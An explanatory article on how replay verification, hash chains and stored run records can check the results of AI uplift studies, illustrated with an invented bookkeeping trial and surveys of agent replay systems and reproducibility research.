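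Researchers could follow AI's effect over many generations of models through a chain of comparisons, each between a new model and the previous one. Each comparison adds some error, and the task may become too easy to reveal differences between later models. The first comparison must also include people working without AI, so researchers who want to build a chain should collect those results while they can still find enough willing participants.

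## How does replay verification work?

The accounting firm reports that its assistant helps people find 6 more mistakes on average. A checker can use replay verification to test whether that number follows from the study's stored records.

Replay verification takes Maria's messages, edits and answers from the record and reruns only the software around her. The whole study can't be run again because Maria has already seen the spreadsheets and would never type exactly the same messages twice.

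Most of the methods come from systems that record AI agents, not human trials, so their use in an uplift study is an inference.

### Five checks

| Check | What runs again | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the assignments | The assignment program, with the stored seed | Someone moved Maria to the other arm | The firm tried several seeds and kept its favourite |
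| Replay a session | The study's app, with Maria's recorded actions and the model's recorded replies | Lost messages, or a submission that doesn't follow from her edits | The model has changed since |
| Rerun the model live | The model, with the recorded requests | The model has changed or disappeared | The stored replies aren't the ones Maria saw |
| Re-grade the submissions | The grader | A changed grader or a mistyped score | The scoring rule was unfair from the start |
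| Rerun the analysis | The analysis script, with the stored scores | Calculation errors | The scores were wrong |

To recompute the assignments, the checker needs the seed, the original program and the list of participants in its original order. If Maria has moved from third to fourth on the list, the same seed may put her in the other arm. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) recorded the seeds used to choose banking tasks for AI agents and to order the three arms, so an outsider can repeat both draws. Repeating a draw doesn't show that the researcher used the first seed they tried. Active Site solved that problem by registering in advance when it would take its random numbers from a public source.

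A session replay feeds Maria's recorded actions back into the app. *The Replay Gap* (2026) describes doing the same for agents by running their recorded actions again in a clean copy of the original software and comparing the code each action returns. In Maria's case, the checker would see whether her recorded edits produce the spreadsheet she handed in.

Rerunning the model live is harder to interpret, because models often reply differently to the same request even when nothing has changed. The system in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often an agent's actions match, without guaranteeing that they will. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest deciding in advance which properties of a result matter for the next step and comparing only those. The firm could, for example, compare which cells the assistant flags and ignore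 its wording.

Replay is also harder when a person took part in the conversation, because their recorded messages can't adapt to new replies as an AI agent could. Maria's second message responded to the assistant's first reply, so it may no longer make sense if the model now gives a different one. The checker should therefore send each recorded request separately, with the conversation as it stood at the time.

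Re-grading gives an exact answer only if the grader is a program. A human grader may give the same report two different marks, so a second marking helps measure the grader's consistency but can't confirm the first mark. The same is true of an AI grader, but if the firm stored the AI's replies, the checker can at least confirm that the firm copied the marks from them correctly.

Rerunning the analysis is the easiest check, and some researchers already make it possible. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) comes with code that rebuilds the data for three of its studies from public sources, repeats the analyses and lists the expected results. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a script recalculates the results of 2,957 agent runs from stored records without calling a model.

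### Why the replay shouldn't take everything from the record

A replay can find a fault only in something it runs. Chawla and Koul (2026) demonstrate this in *Chronicle* with a system that turns recorded agent failures into tests. They built six small agents, each with a tool that did something unsafe. One sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was to sell about $1,000 worth. They then wrote a repaired version of each tool.

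The replay failed all six faulty versions of the tool and passed all six repaired ones when it reused only the first model reply from the record and ran the tool. When it instead reused the recorded result of every step, it gave the faulty and repaired versions the same verdict, because it ran neither.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Running the tools exposed 51 of the changes, including every one that let the unsafe action through, while taking everything from the record exposed none. Another 110 couldn't have shown up in any test of these recordings, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led to the same decision anyway. The remaining 31 affected only details that the test ignored.

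If a replay of Maria's session also takes her score from the record, it can't detect a change in the grader. The firm should re-grade everyone's work, not just Maria's, because a fault in the grader may affect only the kinds of answer she didn't give.

### What the run record has to hold

| Part of the study | What to store |
|---|---|
| Setup | Seed, participant list, assignment program and each person's arm |
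| Tasks | The exact version of every spreadsheet, instruction and answer key |
| Assistant | Model identifier, hidden instructions, settings and app version |
| Conversation | Every full request and reply, including errors and repeated attempts |
| Tools | What the assistant looked up or ran, with the inputs and results |
| Time | When each message, edit and submission happened |
| Work | Edits and the final submission |
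| Grading | The grader's version, its full output and the score |
| Analysis | The script, the software it needs, and every exclusion with its reason |

Software can collect much of this automatically. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to draft safety analyses. For each run, the tool saves the software version, model, seed, settings and the full command that started the run. For each model call, it logs the time, token count, delay and any error.

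The record should contain the settings the software sent, which may differ from the ones the researchers intended. The logs in *Replayable Financial Agents* listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models (temperature controls how random the replies are), but the requests did not include that setting.

More seriously, those logs didn't mark which labels the program had filled in itself. When it couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it used the last label on its list. Similarly, if the firm's grader gave 0 to any file it couldn't open, Maria might appear to have found nothing. Re-grading would produce the same 0, so the check would pass. The grader should instead record that it couldn't read the file.

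The firm also needs an entry for every planned session, including those that crashed or that it later excluded. Otherwise a checker could reproduce the average score from seven sessions without learning that there was an eighth.

A separate log helps show whether the main log is complete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 agent runs. The records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from all of them. A check for tools that the task required detected only half of the damaged records. Comparing the records with a separate log, kept by the part of the software that ran the tools, detected all the damaged ones.

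Some studies of people also keep a second record. *Editrail* (2026) logged 20 people's keystrokes, test results and conversations with GitHub Copilot while they wrote code, and checked the logs against screen recordings.

### Hashes and hash chains

A checker also has to know that nobody has edited the record since the study. A hash function helps by turning any file into a short code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

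The only way to recover a file from its hash is to guess the file's contents and hash each guess. There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes, so two different files are extremely unlikely to share one.

Separate hashes don't protect the order of a log, or show that an entry is missing. A hash chain does this by including the previous hash in each new one:

new hash = hash of (previous hash + new entry)

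A toy hash chain starts from 0. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. A log containing 12, 31 and 29 gives the hashes 12, 15 and 34. If someone later changes the 12 to 13, recomputing the hashes gives 13, 22 and 83, which don't match the originals.

| Entry | Original log | Hash | Altered log | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
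| 2 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 22 |
| 3 | 29 | 34 | 29 | 83 |

Changing the first entry changes every later hash, so a checker who knows that the last hash should be 34 can tell that someone altered the log. Someone could easily find two logs with the same two-digit hash, so real chains use a function such as SHA-256.

Anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, so the firm should send the last hash to an outsider as soon as each session ends. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that signs the record of each agent run with a secret key, gets a timestamp from an outside service and adds an entry to a log that accepts only additions. These measures reveal later edits, but they can't stop someone with the key from signing a false record.

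### How does a replay find the right reply?

Hashes can also match each request to its stored reply. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, a system that stores everything an agent does as a list of events. When the agent calls a model, ActiveGraph hashes the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name, available tools and required output format. It stores the reply with that hash. A replay then works as follows:

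1. The agent's code builds the request again.
2. ActiveGraph hashes the new request.
3. It searches the log for a reply with the same hash.
4. If it finds one, it gives the agent that reply without calling the model.

This method is called content-addressed replay because the content of the request determines which reply the agent gets. In Maria's session, the request would contain her message, the conversation so far and the assistant's hidden instructions. If someone has changed even one word of those instructions since the study, the request for her first message will no longer match the recorded one.

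Harmless differences can also prevent a match. If the app puts the current time in every request, no hash will match. ActiveGraph requires an agent's code to take times from the recorded events and forbids it from generating its own random numbers. Differences in formatting, such as the order of the fields in a request, also change the hash. Researchers can put every request into a standard format before hashing it, but Khatchadourian warns against discarding fields just to get more matches.

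Two identical requests also have the same hash. If Maria presses "try again", the app may send the same request twice and get two different replies. Chronicle handles this by numbering the calls at each step, so the second call gets the second stored reply. But its lookup ignores the request's content, so a changed prompt could still get the old reply. The lookup also misses some changes in the order of calls. A study could use both the hash and the call number to match requests to stored replies.

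#### When no stored reply matches

If a request has no matching recorded reply, the replay can either stop or ask the model for a new reply. To verify a result, it should stop. Continuing would mix recorded replies with new ones, so even a final score that matched the original would be hard to interpret.

A later report, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), says that the October 2026 version of NovaFabric stops by default. This version also reports a failure if any stored reply is left unused at the end. Suppose Maria's record has 14 replies but only 13 of her messages. Every message would get a reply, and only the unused reply would show that a message is missing.

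ActiveGraph has a strict mode that compares new events with recorded ones and stops at the first difference. Its permissive mode, the default for loading a run, calls the model when nothing matches and records the reply as a new event. This helps a developer try out an edited prompt.

After a replay stops, the checker should compare the old and new requests to find the cause. If the only difference is the time of day, they can correct the replay, run it again and report the correction. If they can't explain the difference, they should report that the session didn't reproduce. Leaving the session out would make the record look more reliable than it is.

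### How do the agent systems' replay modes compare?

"Replay" means quite different things in different systems. In DFAH, the framework in *Replayable Financial Agents*, it means running an agent again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. Each replay calls the model again, while most of the other modes use stored replies.

| System and mode | Model's replies | Tool results | What it offers |
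|---|---|---|---|
| DFAH, live rerun | New | New | A measure of how far repeated runs agree |
| DFAH, controlled replay | New | Fixed in advance or set by a rule | The same, without changes in the tools' data |
| Chronicle, full replay | Stored | Stored | The same run, if developers marked every step that can vary |
| Chronicle, cut-point replay | Stored or new, step by step | Stored or new, step by step | A test of new code on an old run |
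| ActiveGraph, permissive | Stored if the hash matches, otherwise new | Stored if the hash matches, otherwise new | A run that can continue after changes |
| ActiveGraph, strict | Stored | Stored | Proof that the log reproduces event by event |
| NovaFabric, mocked | Stored | Stored, for supported tools | The recorded command runs again and any mismatch ends it |
| NovaFabric, forensic | None | None | A record to read, with nothing run again |

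Cut-point replay is probably the most useful kind of replay for an uplift study. The firm could run its current app and grader on the assistant's recorded replies. Chawla and Koul tested this only in three-step runs with simulated model calls, so it may be less reliable in a two-hour session.

NovaFabric has three other modes. "Intervention" tests what would have happened if a reply had been different. The definitions of the other two, "exact" and "semantic", changed within weeks. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September 2026 paper, "exact" replay runs the agent again with the same model, software and data, while "semantic" replay runs it again, possibly with a different model, and compares the meaning of the replies. In the October report, "exact" checks whether the record meets the conditions for an exact rerun, and "semantic" scores how similar the text of the recorded replies is, both without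 running the agent. A study that reports an "exact replay" therefore needs to name the software version and describe what was run.

The September paper also shows why a replay needs the recorded tool results. At that time, mocked replay supplied only the model's recorded replies and ran the tools live. None of the ten test replays called a model, but only two finished. The other eight tried to contact outside systems that didn't respond. The October version can also supply recorded tool results.

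#### What should the checker compare?

Two runs can produce the same result but differ in every other way. DFAH compares the final decision, the tools the agent used and their order, and, if the logs allow it, each tool call's inputs and results. In one of Khatchadourian's examples, an agent decided to quarantine a record with a negative price in all three runs, but it called the tool that refers a case to a human only in the first.

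The firm could make the same mistake by comparing only total scores. A replay in which Maria finds a different set of 31 errors would pass. The checker should compare the cells she corrected and the values she entered, then the total.

### Checking Maria's session

This invented example applies the five checks to Maria. Her run record contains 14 requests to the assistant, 14 replies and a submission with 34 corrections. The grader credited her with 31 of the 40 planted mistakes. Six months later, an outside checker gets these results:

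| Check | On file | New result | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | With assistant | With assistant | Yes |
| Session replay | 14 replies used, 34 corrections | 14 replies used, the same 34 corrections | Yes |
| Re-grading | 31 mistakes found | 29 mistakes found | No |
| Analysis | Uplift of 6 | Uplift of 6 | Yes |
| Live rerun | Assistant flags 37 cells | Assistant flags 36 of the same cells and 2 others | Not exactly |

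The analysis still matches because the script uses the stored scores, so it can't notice that the grader now gives different ones.

To find out why re-grading failed, the checker compares hashes. The hashes of Maria's submission and the answer key are the same as before, but the grader's hash has changed. Version 1.0 of the grader, which the firm used in the study, accepted a corrected value if it was within a dollar of the right one. An employee has since written version 1.1, which requires the value to be right to the cent, so it rejects two corrections that Maria had rounded.

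The checker then runs version 1.0, which gives 31, so the published score was correct under the study's own rules. If the firm had kept only the new version, the checker would know that the grader had changed but couldn't tell whether the original score was right.

Next, the checker re-grades all eight bookkeepers with both versions. People who worked alone rounded more often, because the assistant usually gave exact values. With version 1.1, the treatment arm loses 2 mistakes in total and the control arm loses 6:

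| Grader | With assistant | Without assistant | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 for everyone | 29.0 | 23.0 | 6.0 |
| Version 1.1 for everyone | 28.5 | 21.5 | 7.0 |
| Version 1.0 with assistant, 1.1 without | 29.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 |

The first two results measure slightly different things, and the firm can report both. The third would be an unfair comparison, which could easily happen if the firm updated the grader halfway through marking. Re-grading everyone with a single version would reveal the problem.

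The live rerun doesn't cast doubt on Maria's score, because she worked with the original replies and the small difference could be ordinary variation in the model. If the company that hosts the model had withdrawn it, the live rerun would be impossible, but the other four checks would still work.

### How much can researchers keep without exposing participants?

A full run record can show how fast Maria types, which mistakes she makes and what she tells the assistant about her clients. Keeping less of the record protects her privacy but makes some of the checks impossible.

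| What the firm keeps | Checks that still work |
|---|---|
| The full record | All five |
| Submissions and scores, but only hashes of the conversations | Assignments, re-grading and analysis |
| Scores, with only hashes of everything Maria wrote | Assignments and analysis |

The tool by Tetteh and colleagues stores only hashes of prompts and replies unless the user asks for the full text. If the firm kept only a hash of Maria's submission, it could later confirm that a copy was genuine. But it couldn't re-grade her work without a copy, because the hash doesn't contain her 34 corrections. Similarly, NovaFabric can't supply a tool result during a replay if it kept only the hash.

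Hashes also do little to hide short answers. If Maria's answer is one of 200 cells, anyone can hash all 200 and see which one matches. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random string to each answer before hashing it and keeping the string secret.

Removing sensitive details is another option. NovaFabric stores full prompts and replies by default and searches them for secrets such as access keys, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that its scanner recognizes only certain patterns and can miss passwords and personal data. Removing details can also break a replay. If the firm replaces a client's name in a stored request, a new request with the real name will have a different hash, so the replay has to make the same replacement before hashing.

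The firm could keep the full text in encrypted storage, publish the hashes, and let an approved checker re-grade the text on the firm's premises. Researchers can explain such storage to participants in the consent form. The form in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), a study of an AI tutor, states that the study records and encrypts participants' keystrokes, code edits and conversations with the tutor. The researchers keep an anonymised version and, when the study ends, destroy the key that links it to names. After that, they may be unable to find a participant's data if asked to delete it.

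If a participant withdraws in time, deleting their text would break a hash chain built from the text itself. The firm can avoid this by building the chain from the hash of each text. It can then delete the text and keep the hash, and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

### Has any human trial replayed its sessions?

No published human trial appears to have replayed its sessions to verify the result, although one may have done so under another name. Some studies have part of what a replay would need. The logs from *Intent Graph* (2026), a study of software for exploring data, let researchers reconstruct each participant's path through an analysis and match it to a recording of the session. But the team doesn't share the logs or recordings, so outsiders can't repeat the reconstruction.

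The closest example uses replay for a different purpose. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people to supervise an AI agent through two interfaces. One was an ordinary chat, and the other let people specify what the agent should change and what it should leave alone. The researchers replayed recorded agent runs in both, so the agent performed equally well in each. With the second interface, participants felt more able to recover from errors and trusted the agent more.

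An uplift study could use recorded replies in the same way, to give every participant in the treatment arm identical help. But then participants couldn't ask their own questions, so the study would measure the effect of reading prepared answers rather than using an assistant.

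## How closely do replays match, and what can a match prove?

A replay of Maria's session from stored replies should match exactly, because the model never runs. A live rerun often produces different replies, even if nobody has changed the model.

### Why does the same prompt get different replies?

The software that runs a language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model calculates. If "D14" has a probability of 60% and "D15" has 40%, two runs of the same prompt will pick different cells 48% of the time. Each token also affects the ones after it, so the rest of the reply can differ too.

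Two settings reduce this randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. With a fixed seed, the same probabilities always lead to the same picks. But the probabilities themselves vary slightly on a shared server, and neither setting prevents this.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

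Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason that hosted models' outputs vary at temperature zero. The server would produce the same output if it got exactly the same requests at the same time, but Maria can't control how many other people are using it.

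Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other eight. When the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were the same.

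Such switches are rare for any one token but common over a whole answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the top two tokens were almost tied. In a test on maths problems, run at lower numerical precision, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

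A quick test for this problem can miss it. In one of their experiments, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens but changed the calculations for texts of 256. If the firm tests the assistant with a prompt whose length batching doesn't affect, it may wrongly conclude that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

#### Why a seed doesn't solve this

Suppose the software picks "D14" if its random number is below the probability of "D14", and "D15" otherwise. A fixed seed makes that number the same in every run, say 0.601. If rounding moves the probability from 0.600 in one run to 0.602 in the next, the software picks "D15" in the first and "D14" in the second. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

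OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised only a "best effort" at repeatable replies. In the guide's example, five requests with the same seed and a temperature of zero produced four different texts. All five had the same system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server's configuration. Microsoft warns that longer replies are generally less repeatable, even with a seed.

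Later measurements also found variation at temperature zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the number of distinct replies to a repeated prompt averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 99% for both. Both models are old, but newer ones don't necessarily make replay easier, because many don't let users control the temperature at all:

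- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default.
- Some reasoning models accept only their default temperature while reasoning, according to *M-GATE* (2026).
- DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes sending it the same question twice at temperature zero and getting the same answer with two different derivations.

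Researchers who run an open model themselves have more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a way to get repeatable replies from SGLang, software for running such models. *GYROval* (2026) reports that repeatable serving reduces the server's throughput by roughly a third and that hosted services don't guarantee repeatable replies.

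### What else can change before a live rerun?

A checker may not be able to send the model everything it received during the study. Many current models reason before they reply, and the service often returns this reasoning as a block with no readable text, which the app has to send back later in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Sonnet 5.5's blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If a checker sends them from another account, the server drops them, and the checker gets a normal-looking reply from a model without its earlier reasoning. The firm could avoid this by letting the checker use the firm's account.

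Services can also alter a conversation before the model gets it. OpenAI's service for building agents shortens long conversations in the background by default, so the firm's log may not show exactly what the model received.

The assistant's tools can change too. A web search may return new pages, and the rules for using a tool may change. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted the web-page reader in its managed agent service to addresses that had already appeared in certain parts of the session. An agent that opened a page in September could therefore get an error when it repeats that step.

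The model may have changed without a new name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, or it may no longer be available. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later, which would leave little time to rerun a study that used it.

Switching to a newer model can also change default settings. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't set the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons, runs at medium effort, whereas the same request ran at high effort on Claude Opus 5.

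### What should count as a match?

Whether two runs match depends on what the checker compares. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 data problems three times each. All three runs reached the same decision on 84% of the problems, used the same set of tools on 56%, and used the same tools in the same order on 26%.

The opposite can also happen. On a few compliance cases, another model used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions, so the firm can't assume that runs with the same steps will reach the same decision.

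Agreement also depends on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. The same model will therefore look more consistent in a study that reports agreement over three runs than in one that reports it over eight.

### The AppWorld replays

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the choice of comparison can matter even when no model runs. They took all 71 failed runs from a set of 147 old runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, and reran the agent's recorded code in fresh copies of AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which AI agents do tasks by writing code. As in the replay of Maria's session from stored replies, only the surrounding software ran.

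They replayed each run twice under each of two policies, for a total of 284 attempts. The first policy used the study's declared settings, including a seed of 123. The second also reset the random number generator to 123 before every recorded interaction. A run counted as a match only if both attempts reproduced all the printed text, the recorded database changes and the test results.

Of the 71 runs, 42 matched under the declared settings and 68 matched with the resets. Two of the remaining three differed only in the wording of an error message, and the third didn't finish in time.

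| What had to match | Declared settings | With resets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text, databases and test results | 42 | 68 | 26 |
| Databases and test results | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Most mismatches came from logins. When the agent logged in to an app, AppWorld gave it a temporary pass with a randomly chosen expiry time. If the random number generator was at a different point in its sequence during the replay, the printed expiry time was different. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both policies. Of the 30 with more logins, one matched under the declared settings and 27 with the resets. The original software may have reset its generator in a similar way, but Liu and Lu couldn't confirm this.

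Under the declared settings, 25 replays had stopped at a different expiry time. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code, 24 replays ended with the right databases and test results, and one again didn't finish. That raises the number of matches from 42 to 66. Ignoring the wording of the two error messages raises the other total from 68 to 70, so the gap between the totals shrinks from 26 to four.

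The last four mismatches were real differences in the entries of the simulated phone's database, including its password-reset codes. AppWorld's tests didn't check those entries, so the test results still matched.

The looser comparison isn't always better. The recorded code ran the same way whatever the expiry times were, but a live agent might have reacted to them. The firm can ignore an expiry time on the screen if it is checking whether Maria's submission deserved 31 points, but not if it is checking whether the app showed her the right information.

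#### What a full match can leave out

Two replays can pass every check and still behave differently afterwards. Liu and Lu took one run that matched under both policies and gave each copy the same extra instruction, to send a password-reset code. Both copies printed the same response but stored different codes, because their random number generators were in different states. When they first set both generators to the same state, the codes matched.

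A second test found a difference with a more practical effect. After logout on both copies, one still accepted an old login pass and added a row to its playlist records, while the other rejected the pass. The earlier comparison hadn't covered which passes were valid on each copy.

If the checker replayed Maria's first spreadsheet and then let the app choose the next one at random, the first might match perfectly, but the app could choose a different second one. The firm therefore needs to record the state of the random number generator, or at least every random choice the app made.

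The number of matches also depends on when the databases are exported. If Liu and Lu had exported them after running AppWorld's tests, matches with the resets would have fallen from 68 to 58, because the tests changed which database the export read. The original data were still intact. The firm should save a copy of Maria's work before the grader opens it.

These rates apply to one old version of AppWorld and one set of failed runs. In a smaller check of 12 runs from another test environment, the researchers found no mismatches in what they compared. The study's results therefore aren't enough to predict how often replays in an uplift harness would match.

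### Replaying decisions made by a finance agent

A checker also has to find the right files. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* with QuantHarness, a system in which AI agents turn written requests into trading strategies. An AI reviewer decides whether to approve each strategy, and the system saves the approved version.

The test used 44 records from 30 tasks. In 16 tasks, with one record each, the system saved the approved strategy unchanged. In the other 14, the researchers added a harmless comment to the file after approval, then tested each task with and without a safeguard that compares the file with the approved version. The safeguard blocked all 14 changed files, and without it the system saved them all.

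The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 up to 12 lookups to find the evidence in each record. A second program used what GPT-5.5 found to rerun the checks on the strategy, test it on past market data and work out whether the system should have saved it.

| What GPT-5.5 could search | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files with descriptive names, links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
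| The same files without that organization | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

A replay needed every required file, so finding 43% of the evidence wasn't enough. The 12-lookup limit made finding every file much harder without the index, because only the organized version let GPT-5.5 request several types of file at once. A checker with more time might have found everything in the unorganized files, but more time wouldn't have helped with only the final files, because the intermediate ones weren't there. The firm should keep the intermediate files and label them, for example as "Maria's submission before grading".

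The 44 successes are also successes only in a narrow sense. The replay reused the AI reviewer's recorded verdict instead of asking for a new one, and it didn't require the trading results to be identical. In 14 of the 44, the replay correctly reproduced a bad outcome, in which the system saved a file that nobody had approved.

### Why a person's session can't continue after a reply changes

In Maria's live rerun, the assistant left out one of the 37 cells it had originally flagged and added two others. Suppose this happened in the third reply, and Maria asked about the missing cell in her recorded fourth message. If the checker sends that message in the new conversation, Maria will seem to ask about a cell the assistant never mentioned.

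The real Maria might have asked about one of the new cells instead, and found another planted mistake or wasted ten minutes on a false alarm. From that point, her recorded messages and edits no longer show what she would have done.

An AI agent can continue from the new reply, and researchers can repeat the run many times. A language model playing Maria could also continue, but its choices would only be guesses at what she would do.

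Even a high match rate for each reply leaves a good chance of a change somewhere in a long session. Suppose each reply has a 98% chance of matching, regardless of whether the others do:

- Maria's 14 replies: 0.98¹⁴ = 75% chance that all match
- A session with 23 replies: 0.98²³ = 63%
- Four sessions with 23 replies each: 0.98⁹² = 16%

If the checker requires every word to match, the chance that all the replies match may be much lower. At the 46% match rate from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's maths test, even five replies would all match only 2% of the time.

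Resending each request separately, with the original conversation before it, shows how closely the model's new replies match the original ones. But it can't produce a new score for Maria or a new estimate of uplift.

Random variation in the replies doesn't make the original uplift wrong. Some bookkeepers get a slightly better reply than others by luck, just as some sleep better the night before. This makes their scores vary more, but the study's margin of error already includes that variation. But after a lasting change in the model, the original result may not apply to the new version.

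### What does a match prove?

If every check that uses stored data matches, running the stored sessions through the stored software produces the published result. That rules out a mistyped average, a lost submission or a grader that gives different marks from the ones on file, as long as the replay ran the part of the harness where the error would occur and the checker compared that part's output.

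But a study can pass all these checks and still have serious problems:

| What the match doesn't prove | How the firm's replay could match anyway |
|---|---|
| That chance decided who got the assistant | An employee knew the seed and arranged the list of names to suit it |
| That the arms were fair | People with the assistant had an extra half hour |
| That the record is honest | An employee added corrections to Maria's file before the firm stored it |
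| That the assistant caused the gain | The better bookkeepers happened to get the assistant |

Some of these problems can leave evidence in the record. A checker who reads the timestamps may notice the extra half hour even though the replay matches.

The last problem can occur even if the firm does everything properly. If the checker replays the same eight sessions 100 times, the uplift will be six every time, but the estimate will be no more precise because the replays add no new people.

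## How much trust does a reproduced result deserve?

A full replay can confirm that the firm's stored sessions give an uplift of 6 mistakes. It can't show whether another reasonable analysis of the same scores would also give 6, or whether the assistant would help other bookkeepers as much. *What is replication?*, a paper on how scientists test published claims, has a different word for each kind of check, and Kelly and colleagues apply the same words to AI trials:

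| Check | Data | Analysis | At the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | An outsider runs the firm's script on its stored scores |
| Robustness | Same | Different | An outsider compares medians instead of averages |
| Replicability | New | Same question | Another firm runs the study with its own bookkeepers |

Suppose the four people with the assistant found 31, 30, 29 and 26 mistakes, and the four without it found 27, 26, 25 and 14. Anyone who runs the script gets averages of 29 and 23, so the uplift of 6 is reproducible. An analyst who compares medians gets 29.5 and 25.5, an uplift of 4. Another analyst leaves out the person who found 14, because she went home early, and gets an uplift of 3. All three analyses give a positive uplift, but the largest estimate is twice the smallest.

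Passing one of these three checks is weak evidence that a result will pass the others. Kelly and colleagues report that the correlations between the three are close to zero in published research.

### Four levels of openness

Kelly and colleagues propose four levels of openness, and want researchers to make stronger claims only when their study reaches a higher one:

1. Disclosure: the researchers report which open-science practices they followed, such as registering a plan or publishing data, and how.
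2. Sharing: they put the data, code and materials where other people can get them.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the shared material is complete, that the code produces the reported results, and that the registered plan is older than the data.
4. Repeatability: independent teams test whether the result is reproducible, robust and replicable.

The top two levels overlap, because anyone who runs the code and gets the reported results has already done most of a reproducibility check. A study at a high level can still be wrong, because an unfair comparison can pass every inspection.

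Sharing data often isn't enough even for reproducibility. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* tested 25 psychology articles that had earned a badge for publishing their data. The researchers reproduced the main values in nine articles on their own and in six more with the authors' help. They couldn't fully reproduce the other ten, mostly because the articles described the analysis unclearly. Of the 789 values checked, 37 were still off by more than 10%, but these errors didn't seem to affect any conclusions. Analysis scripts would have removed much of the guesswork, which is a good reason for the firm to publish its own.

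*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers from 62 journals. Kelly and colleagues cite it as evidence that results are more reproducible in journals that require authors to share data. They treat this as proof that the requirement works, but journals with strict rules may also attract more careful authors.

Code can run without crashing and still give a wrong result. Kelly and colleagues report that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors. If the firm's script counts Maria twice, every outsider who runs it will get the same wrong count. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the code or write a new version without looking at the old one.

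### How often do published results hold up?

The best evidence comes from large projects in the social and behavioural sciences, which published their results in *Nature* in April 2026. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalyzed one claim from each of 100 studies, using the original data and whatever method they could justify. Of these reanalyses:

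- 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study.
- 24% found no effect or were inconclusive.
- 2% found the opposite effect.

Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an estimate within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. If a study reported an uplift of 0.40, a reanalysis had to fall between 0.35 and 0.45 to count. With a range four times as wide, from 0.20 to 0.60, the share rose to 57%. A reader can therefore be more confident in the direction of a typical result than in its size.

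*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a separate project by Brodeur and colleagues, found more stable effect sizes. The median effect was 99% of the original, and 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The median can be this close to 100% even if many individual estimates change, as long as some grow and others shrink. More experienced teams found lower robustness, so a result that holds up in one reanalysis may not hold up when a more experienced team repeats the exercise.

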